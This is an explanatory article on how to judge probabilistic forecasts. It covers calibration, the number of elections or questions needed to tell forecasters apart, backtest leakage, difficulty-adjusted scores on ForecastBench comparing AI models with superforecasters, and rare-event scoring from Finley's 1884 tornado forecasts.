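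One simple procedure uses only the record of past forecasts and rain. For each whole percentage, the forecaster keeps a tally of whether rain has been more or less frequent than that percentage on the days given that forecast. Rain can't have been less frequent than 0 per cent or more frequent than 100, so there must be two neighbouring values, such as 43 and 44, where rain has fallen on at least 43 per cent of the days forecast at 43 and at most 44 per cent of the days forecast at 44. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain would make the tally at 43 worse or the tally at 44 better, depending on the pick, and a dry day would do the opposite. If the odds of the draw are chosen well, these effects nearly cancel, and the errors become small relative to the growing number of days.

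A forecaster can therefore have a good reliability diagram without having expertise. Foster and Hart argue that expertise lies in sorting days into groups with similar outcomes, and that the Brier score is a better test of it. Their method for calibrating forecasts without losing that expertise, "calibeating", replaces each forecast with the percentage of earlier days with the same forecast that had rain. If it has rained on 60 per cent of the days when the forecaster said 80, the next forecast of 80 per cent becomes 60. In the long run this lowers the average Brier score by the full calibration error, from 0.228 to 0.208 in the invented record, and the proof requires no assumption about the weather.

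Weather services do something similar when they correct the share of wet runs in an ensemble. The method is less useful to a political forecaster who has said 80 per cent only six times, because the share that came true could easily be far from its long-run value.

Foster and Hart's result was for the Brier score. In September, Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, asked whether it extends to other proper scores with a limited range, which excludes the logarithmic score. If the calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under all of these scores. But calibeating under the Brier score may not carry over to the others. They constructed two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score. A stricter method, which groups days by both the original forecast and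 its replacement, works for all of these scores.

Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30 per cent, but it rains on only 20 per cent of the days with a forecast of 40 per cent. That person would have done better to leave the umbrella at home on those days. If the forecasts are calibrated, nobody can gain by treating a forecast of 40 per cent as some other number.

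### How far luck can move a point

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will miss the diagonal by chance. If n independent events each have a probability p, the share that happens will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p in 95 per cent of samples. For events with a probability of 70 per cent, this gives the following margins.

| Number of independent outcomes | Margin either way |
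|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points |
| 50 | 13 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points |

A forecaster needs four times as many outcomes to halve the margin. The margins apply to each point separately, so someone who spreads 500 forecasts evenly over ten groups has only 50 in each. In a group of that size, events forecast at 70 per cent could easily happen 60 or 80 per cent of the time by luck.

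Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that ten independent events can reveal only extreme miscalibration. Very confident forecasts are even harder to test, because a 1-in-20 surprise should occur about once in 80 years of US presidential elections.

There can also be many more forecasts than outcomes. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of election predictions. Gelman and colleagues note that these included a new prediction for the same race on every date one was available, and that all the races took place in a few election years.

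### How many elections would be enough?

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long such comparisons would take. They first compared a forecaster who picks the winner 75 per cent of the time, FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5 per cent chance of being ahead and a 12.5 per cent chance of being behind. The chance of being ahead passes 95 per cent only after 24 elections, or 96 years. To pass the same threshold, a forecaster who is right 95 per cent of the time needs 6 elections, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time needs 559.

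It takes much longer to tell which of two good forecasters is better. Suppose the favourite has an 89 per cent chance of winning each election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89 per cent and another always says 85. The first has the better Brier score only if favourites have won more than 87 per cent of the elections so far, and the expected difference in their scores is just 0.0016. Grimmer and colleagues found that it would take 2,588 years for the better forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. It would take 100 years if the other forecaster always said 70 per cent.

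They are mistaken in writing that the results are identical if absolute error replaces the Brier score. Absolute error is not a proper score, and the more extreme forecast has the lower average error whenever favourites have won more than half the elections. The forecaster who says 89 per cent would therefore have a 97 per cent chance of leading after only three elections.

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which seems to offer a much larger sample. But if the polls underestimate a candidate in Wisconsin, they will probably do so in Michigan too. Grimmer and colleagues express the problem with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

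variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Here N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If ρ is 0.2, the 50 state results from one election give as much information as 4.6 independent results, and the 500 from ten elections give as much as about 46. Using thousands of counties instead of states could not raise the figure for one election above 5, even if county results were no more correlated than state results.

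The formula assumes that every state is equally hard to predict, but many are safe for one party and provide little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Grimmer and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew thousands of years of election maps from it, and measured how long it would take to reliably distinguish that model from four rivals.

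| Rival forecast | Brier score on state winners | Squared error on electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,116 years |
| *The Economist* | 84 years | 1,208 years |
| PredictIt, a prediction market | 88 years | 132 years |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 years | 116 years |

These are best-case figures, because in the simulation neither the voters nor the quality of the polls ever changes.

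### Scoring vote shares instead of winners

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on *The Economist*'s forecasts, replied that the comparison with coin flips discards too much information. Forecasters predict the size of a victory as well as the winner, he writes in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024). A count of correct winners gives the 1984 landslide the same weight as the near-tie of 2000, though nobody who had looked at the evidence would have treated 1984 as a coin flip. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a random guesser wouldn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic.

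Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and picked the winner 85 per cent of the time could not be distinguished from a coin flipper until 2028. Gelman replied that this calculation again considers only who won.

The vote-share errors in their own paper allow a rough test of Gelman's point. The table below compares them, in percentage points, with the error of a forecaster who always predicts an even split of the two-party vote.

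| Election | Always 50% | Average forecast from the economy and incumbency | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2016 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

FiveThirtyEight called three of the four winners, and a coin flipper would do at least as well 31 per cent of the time. Its vote-share forecasts were closer than an even split in all four elections, as was the average forecast based on the economy and incumbency. Vote shares therefore give more information about whether a forecaster beats a naive guess. But the advantage over the even split is less secure over a longer period. Forecasts based on the economy and incumbency missed by 5.0 points in 2000 and 2.9 in 2004, when an even split would have missed by 0.3 and 1.2. Over the eight elections from 1992 to 2020, their average error was 2.1 points,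 compared with 2.3 for the even split.

Vote shares provide little evidence about which of the two serious methods is better. FiveThirtyEight's forecast was 1.9 points closer to the result than the other method's in 2008, but 1.7 points further away in 2020. Because the gap varies so much between elections, it would take hundreds of them to confirm an average difference of about 0.15 points. Scoring a number instead of a winner doesn't always help either. In the simulation, it still took many elections to tell forecasts apart by their electoral vote predictions. Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues here. He thinks the data can rule out poor forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance in 2016, but can't identify the best of the reasonable ones.

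### Weather cases are correlated too

One storm can spoil the forecast at hundreds of weather stations, and a weather pattern that lasts a week can spoil it for several days in a row. Kocsis and Baran's 1.4 million comparisons of wind forecasts, at 9,246 stations over 153 days, are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent ones. If the average correlation between stations' errors on the same day were only 0.01, the variance formula would give the equivalent of about 99 independent comparisons a day, or about 15,000 in all. Correlation between days would reduce that total further.

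T, the number of separate occasions, grows by 365 a year for a weather service but by one every four years for an election forecaster. Only the weather service can wait for the second term of the formula to shrink.

### What a season of questions can decide

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, which compares AI forecasting bots with human professionals. The two sides are compared by a head-to-head score, which for a yes-or-no question is

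100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals in the summer 2026 tournament beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5 per cent of the time.

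This does not show that the teams are equal, because the p-value implies a margin of roughly 6 points either way. The results are consistent with bots that typically gave the actual outcome a probability anywhere from 6 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher than the professionals did. In the spring tournament, the professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. If results vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take about 19,000 questions.

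A sample of this size can still be enough to establish a larger difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20.03 points over 93 questions, with an interval from 11.41 to 28.63. The bots have clearly improved since then, but their further gain between spring and summer 2026 is not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

The result also depends on whether one counts wins or averages the margins. Metaculus found that the professionals did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions in spring, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero.

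Anyone who checks a leaderboard after every question and stops at the first significant gap will mistake luck for skill too often, because each check is another chance for an ordinary 95 per cent interval to be wrong. Choe and Ramdas designed their intervals to avoid this. There is a 95 per cent probability that every interval in the sequence is right, so people can check as often as they like and stop when they choose.

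### Testing forecasters on the past

Because new outcomes arrive slowly, developers want to test their forecasters on old ones, which is called backtesting. It works well for weather models. A developer can train a model on records up to 2020, give it the state of the atmosphere on each day of 2021, and compare its forecasts with what followed. The model receives only that data, and the test covers every day and every grid point, so nobody picks cases based on what happened. The developer must still avoid testing fifty versions on 2021 and reporting only the best.

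AI systems that answer questions about events are trained on text, much of it about the events they are tested on. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which later information gets into these backtests.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2021 had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew that the question had already resolved could deduce that the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early and could be answered this way. In another dataset, the share was at least 10 per cent.

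Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question on whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

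Search engines can also reveal later information when results are limited by date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can give hints even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

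A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November meeting. They suggest using only events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or only events after the model's release.

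They show that leaks like these could have raised the scores in published studies, but they do not prove that the leaks did. The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as FutureEval does, and wait for the outcomes.

Test results on correlated questions can be misleading even when no answers have leaked to the systems. Suppose AI systems in September 2024 answer hundreds of questions about US policy in 2025. A well-calibrated system would allow for either candidate winning the November election. A system that assumed one winner would have about an even chance of being right, and if it was, it would probably get the best score. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one election helps in only one of them.

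## How can forecasters be compared when questions differ in difficulty?

David has an average Brier score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.22 a simple baseline scores on the questions he answered (lower is better). Carla has a lower average score, 0.05, but the baseline scores 0.04 on her questions, so she would have done better to copy it.

Their questions differed in how uncertain the outcomes were. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who always states the correct base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 for coin tosses but only 0.0475 for events with a 5 per cent chance. In the example, Carla's baseline would fit events that happen about 4 per cent of the time, and David's would fit events that happen a third of the time.

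Differences between questions can swamp differences between forecasters. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven AI models a briefing on each of 40 questions and scored their forecasts. The question accounted for 85.2 per cent of the variation in Brier scores and the model for only 0.5 per cent, though seven models are too few to pin down the smaller figure. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, shows a similar pattern. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62 per cent of the variation there to question difficulty. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not Allan Murphy, who split the Brier score into parts.)

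### Comparing people on the same questions

The simplest way is to compare forecasters only on questions that both of them answered. Kevin Murphy tested a forecasting system called BLF on ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. On the Brier Index, the 0-to-100 version of the Brier score on which higher is better, BLF scored 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5. But Grok had answered only the October questions, and BLF scored lower on those than on the November ones. On the questions both answered, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which could easily be due to luck.

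Sharing questions also reduces the effect of luck. If two forecasters say f and g, and the outcome o is 1 or 0, their Brier scores differ by

(f − o)² − (g − o)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2o)

Changing the outcome of a question changes the difference between two people's scores by twice the gap between their forecasts, so the standard deviation of that difference is never more than the gap. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) extends this limit to a whole tournament. Over N independent questions, the difference in average scores has a standard deviation below δ/√N, where δ is the typical gap between the two people's forecasts. With 100 questions and a typical gap of 10 percentage points, the limit is 0.01, so a difference of more than 0.02 is good evidence of skill. The author won a contest on the 2010 football World Cup by a much smaller margin, 0.002.

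However, forecasters often answer few of the same questions, because people choose what to forecast and developers release new AI models after old questions have closed. Comparing them then requires an estimate of how hard each question was.

### Skill scores and weather baselines

Meteorologists use a skill score, which expresses a score as an improvement over a stated baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

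A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100 per cent and the baseline has 0. Carla's skill is −25 per cent and David's is 18 per cent.

Climatology and persistence are two standard baselines for weather. Persistence assumes that present conditions will continue. Suppose it rains in Albany on 40 per cent of all days, on 60 per cent of days after a wet day and on 27 per cent of days after a dry one. A forecaster who says 100 per cent after every wet day and 0 after every dry one scores 0.32, worse than the 0.24 for climatology. A forecaster who says 60 and 27 per cent instead scores 0.21. A weather service that scores 0.20 then has a skill of 17 per cent over climatology but only 6 per cent over this second form of persistence.

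Persistence is hard to beat a few hours ahead. Two weeks ahead, today's weather is of almost no use for prediction, and climatology is the stronger baseline. For a climate projection, an extension of the recent trend is a fairer baseline than "no further warming", which would be too easy to beat.

The climatology must also fit each place and season. Suppose it rains on 90 per cent of days at one station and 10 per cent at another. A forecaster who gives those same probabilities every day adds nothing to the climatology, and scores 0.09. If the baseline is instead the two stations' pooled frequency of 50 per cent, it scores 0.25, and the forecaster appears to have a skill of 64 per cent. The forecaster's skill is zero when measured against each station's own climatology.

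To demonstrate the problem, Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, drew artificial forecasts at random from the climates of two places. The forecasts scored positive skill on common measures, and their scores rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

Even with a suitable baseline for every question, the order of averaging can decide who wins. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5 per cent base rate. Emma predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50 per cent for each coin toss. Frank states the base rate for the rare events but lowers his score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. (The names and the skill scores are added here.)

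| | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Skill calculated from the overall averages | 16% | 34% |
| Skill calculated for each group, then averaged | 50% | 20% |

Frank does better on the overall average because uncertain questions have more room for improvement. Calculating skill for each group gives rare events equal weight, but the ratio is unstable when the baseline's score is small. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance to each of ten events with a base rate of 5 per cent. The forecaster's skill is −300 per cent if none happens and +3 per cent if one happens.

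### What can replace climatology for event questions?

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, researchers know how uncertain each question is because they can replay the simulated world. For questions about real events, they have neither the true probability nor an agreed climatology, and the substitute they choose can change how a forecast is judged. Suppose a forecaster gave the ceasefire a 70 per cent chance and the governments signed. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.09.

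| Baseline | Baseline's probability | Baseline's Brier score | Forecaster's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Base rate for all wars | 8% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Base rate for these governments' talks | 40% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Market price | 75% | 0.06 | −0.03 |

**A constant 50 per cent.** Metaculus uses this for its baseline score, which Kevin Murphy gives for yes-or-no questions as

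baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to what happened) + 1)

A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and certainty about the right outcome scores 100. The 50 per cent baseline needs no data, but it is too easy to beat. About 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, so a forecaster could average about 12 points without reading the questions by answering 30 per cent every time.

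*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six AI models on resolved Polymarket questions without giving them news or prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a constant forecast equal to the base rate, the share of yes outcomes, scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11 to 15 per cent relative to the constant forecast. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, which was worse than the constant forecast.

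Li and colleagues calculated this base rate from the same outcomes they used for scoring, so nobody could have known it in advance. They also pooled nine subjects, so, as with the two weather stations, a model that knew only how often each type of question resolves yes could appear skilful. Scores differed more between subjects than between models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the largest gap they report between two Claude models on shared questions was 0.009.

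**The market price.** The improvement over the market is

(price − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

The market price for a question reflects what traders know about it, so it is a hard baseline to beat. But many questions have no market, or have one with too few trades for the price to be reliable. A forecaster can also match the price by copying it.

Subtracting the market's score does not expose the copying, because if everyone answers the same questions, it changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was. Vaticinus Research, whose authors also build forecasting systems, explains this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) and instead measures how much a forecast improves the logarithmic score of a prediction that already uses the price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, standard AI models improved that score by about 0.001,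 which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1 per cent. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, or 9 per cent, but only one round had human forecasts. Outside systems that could do research improved it somewhat more than the standard models did, though Vaticinus calls that result fragile.

**Other forecasters.** Metaculus also has a peer score:

peer score = 100 × ln(own probability for what happened ÷ geometric mean of the others')

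If two others gave the ceasefire 50 and 72 per cent, their geometric mean is 60, and the forecaster who said 70 gets 15 points. The peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. But the same forecasts earn fewer points against strong rivals, and a person can gain by choosing questions that attract weaker forecasters.

**Estimated difficulty.** A two-way fixed-effects model treats each score as a sum:

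score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance error

Two forecasters who never answered the same questions can still be compared if a third answered both sets. Suppose human experts scored 0.08 on questions from 2024, and an old AI model scored 0.14 on the same questions. In 2026, the old model scores 0.20 on new questions and a new model scores 0.15. The old model's results suggest that the new questions are harder by 0.06, so the new model would have scored about 0.09 on the 2024 questions, just behind the experts.

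The estimate fails if the old model has become worse at forecasting, for instance because its knowledge is out of date. It also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. *An IRT forecasting model* relaxes this assumption by adapting a method from educational testing. It estimates people's expertise together with each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong forecasters from weak ones.

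### When the forecast was made

A question usually becomes easier as its deadline approaches. Suppose forecasters are predicting whether a ceasefire will begin by 31 March. If there is still no ceasefire on 1 March, a forecaster has two months of evidence that nobody had on 1 January. In the last week of March, almost anyone can give a confident and probably correct answer.

Tournaments often deal with this by scoring each person's current forecast every day and averaging the daily scores. This works only if people forecast on the same days. Suppose the 90 days to the deadline pass without a ceasefire. Someone who said 50 per cent for 60 days and 10 per cent for the last 30 gets an average score of 0.17. Someone who joined for the last 30 days and also said 10 per cent gets 0.01, although the two agreed whenever both had a forecast. One solution is to compare each forecast with others made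 at about the same time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, each from a different person.

Averaging over days can also make a proper score improper if the question closes early. For example, a forecaster might think the governments are equally likely to sign on day 30 or not at all. If they sign, each of the first 30 daily scores counts for one-thirtieth of the average. If they don't, the question runs for 90 days and each counts for one-ninetieth. Errors on those 30 days therefore count three times as much if the governments sign, and the forecaster can expect the best score by reporting 75 per cent instead of the 50 per cent they believe. The organiser can avoid this by dividing the total by 90 in both cases and scoring the days after a signing as zero.

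Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the split of the Brier score into calibration and discrimination was designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. The split does not easily fit tournaments that mix topics and time periods and let people update their forecasts.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark for AI forecasters, accounts for timing by comparing each forecast with the market price at that moment. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and current prices. Both the models' and the market's scores generally improved as the outcome approached. Several models beat the market well in advance, but traders took in late news faster, and the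 market was ahead at the end. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made in the last three hours.

On the remaining forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a margin of 0.006. Betting a dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average. Grok 4 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.189 against 0.194), but bets based on its forecasts would have returned less (86 cents against 91). A bet's profit depends on whether the forecast is right where it differs from the market price, and the Brier score does not measure that.

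### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

In the original version of ForecastBench, humans and AI models answered the same 200 questions, so their scores could be compared without adjusting for difficulty. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found that superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best of 17 models. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024. New models have since answered new questions every two weeks, so they now have to be compared with people who never saw those questions.

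Each round has 250 questions of each of two types, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*:

- Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated data. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. Forecasters answer for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
- Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

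Entrants on the main leaderboard, called the tournament leaderboard, may use search tools and combine models. They also receive the market's forecast, usually from ten days before their answers are due.

The adjusted score for each question is

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. If the price was 80 per cent and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90 per cent scored 0.01, which is 0.03 better than the market. Dataset questions have no price, so their difficulty comes from a two-way fixed-effects model. The institute converts the average for each type of question into a Brier Index and then averages the two indices. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

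The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the ranking by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. So the adjustment helps a great deal when forecasters answer different questions, at least if real forecasters resemble the simulated ones.

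### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In autumn 2025 superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues moved the central estimate to May 2027.

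AI matched the superforecasters sooner than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, while systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values of 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

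These p-values do not prove equality, but the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time. FutureEval uses fresh human forecasts, and its results are also consistent with parity, since its professionals had no statistically clear lead over the best bots in summer 2026.

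Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim. It has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* argued that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that about eight people forecast each question, whereas even a basic client commission uses at least 16. Developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters.

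The institute's result therefore covers one group of superforecasters under one set of conditions, and a well-organised team might have scored better. But the human score was already the median of a group. A reader of the institute's autumn 2025 post objected that this was unfair to AI, because a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

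Good Judgment's other main complaint was that AI models' prompts include market prices. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. But the superforecasters also saw prices. Dominus found them on all 90 market questions in the human set, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed "about right".

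AI models score much better on market questions when they are given the market price. In the institute's own runs, they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

### How many forecasters beat the price?

Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions in August 2026. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

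Dominus describes this as scoring worse than the price the forecasters were shown, which overstates the result. The test uses the institute's adjusted score, which measures difficulty by the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompts and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. An entry that matched the price in its prompt could still fall short by about 0.008. Some entries may have been made without any price, because the tournament leaderboard had only 273 entries and the institute also runs models without prices. Dominus's separate count for that leaderboard is a better guide. Of the 273 entries, 239 scored no better than the due-date price and 204 scored no better than the older one, so most entrants would still have done at least as well by copying the older price.

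Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the due-date price. Their average scores were better by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively, and each difference is significant if tested alone. Dominus defends testing them alone because others had singled them out before the reanalysis. That is a good reason for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before any outcomes were known, but a weaker one for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored well on many of the same questions. Still, copying the older price in the prompt cannot by itself explain why Cassi scored better than the due-date price.

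The reanalysis also found that the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute's formula explains why. It adds the average difficulty of all market questions to every adjusted score, and that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved. In August the superforecasters' adjusted score was therefore 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, and

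100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6

which matches the leaderboard.

Everyone's score on a given date includes the same amount, so this did not cause Cassi's system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. But it does make comparing figures from different dates misleading. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the published index that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50 per cent larger than the superforecasters'. With the same forecasts and August's average difficulty, it would have been about 33 per cent larger. The rise also narrows the gaps between market scores, which could in principle change the overall ranking because the institute takes the square roots of the market and dataset indexes before averaging them.

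In July the institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, nobody needs to estimate how much harder one set was than another. But a small lead would still be difficult to confirm. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters on market questions was 0.0047. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, a lead of that size could take about 1,800 shared questions to reach two standard deviations.

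## How should rare events be scored?

When an event is very rare, a forecaster can be right nearly every time and still be useless. Meteorologists learned this in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. Finley divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts, as Allan Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). He stated whether conditions in each district were favourable for tornadoes, usually twice a day from March to May. He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none.

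| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 per cent. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time.

Gilbert and others soon proposed better measures, and meteorologists still use several of them. Each leaves something out.

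| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 | 96.6% | Nearly everything about tornadoes, because quiet periods dominate |
| Hit rate | 28 ÷ 51 | 55% | False alarms: constant warnings would score 100% |
| False alarm ratio | 72 ÷ 100 | 72% | Missed tornadoes: one correct warning all season would score a perfect 0 |
| Critical success index (Gilbert) | 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.23 | Correct forecasts of no tornado, and hits due to luck |
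| Peirce's measure | 28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 | 0.52 | Most of the harm from false alarms when events are rare |

The philosopher C. S. Peirce's measure falls only from 0.52 to 0.47 if the false alarms triple to 216. The odds ratio, another common measure, is easy to misread. Here it is 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a forecast of one as after a forecast of none. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather research centre, wrongly says that a tornado forecast had odds of 45 to 1 of being a hit, although 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

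Finley's forecasts look more useful when treated as probabilities. A tornado followed 28 per cent of the "favourable" forecasts and 0.85 per cent of the "unfavourable" ones. Stating those two percentages would have given an average Brier score of 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for saying 1.8 per cent every time, a skill of 14 per cent. (This slightly overstates Finley's skill, because the percentages come from the same record.) If "favourable" meant 100 per cent and "unfavourable" meant 0, the score would be 0.0339, much worse than the baseline. In 1885, 65 years before Brier's paper, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that is algebraically the same as this skill score and gives 0.142 for Finley's table.

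### Judging forecasters only after disasters

After a disaster, people look for someone who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines that followed the 2008 financial crisis, such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". The dilemma is that if the public judges forecasters only on disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

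Suppose a financial crisis has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year. Every year, Grace forecasts a 5 per cent chance and Henry forecasts 90 per cent. Five crises occur in a century.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Grace (5%) | Henry (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 crisis years | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The 95 quiet years | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
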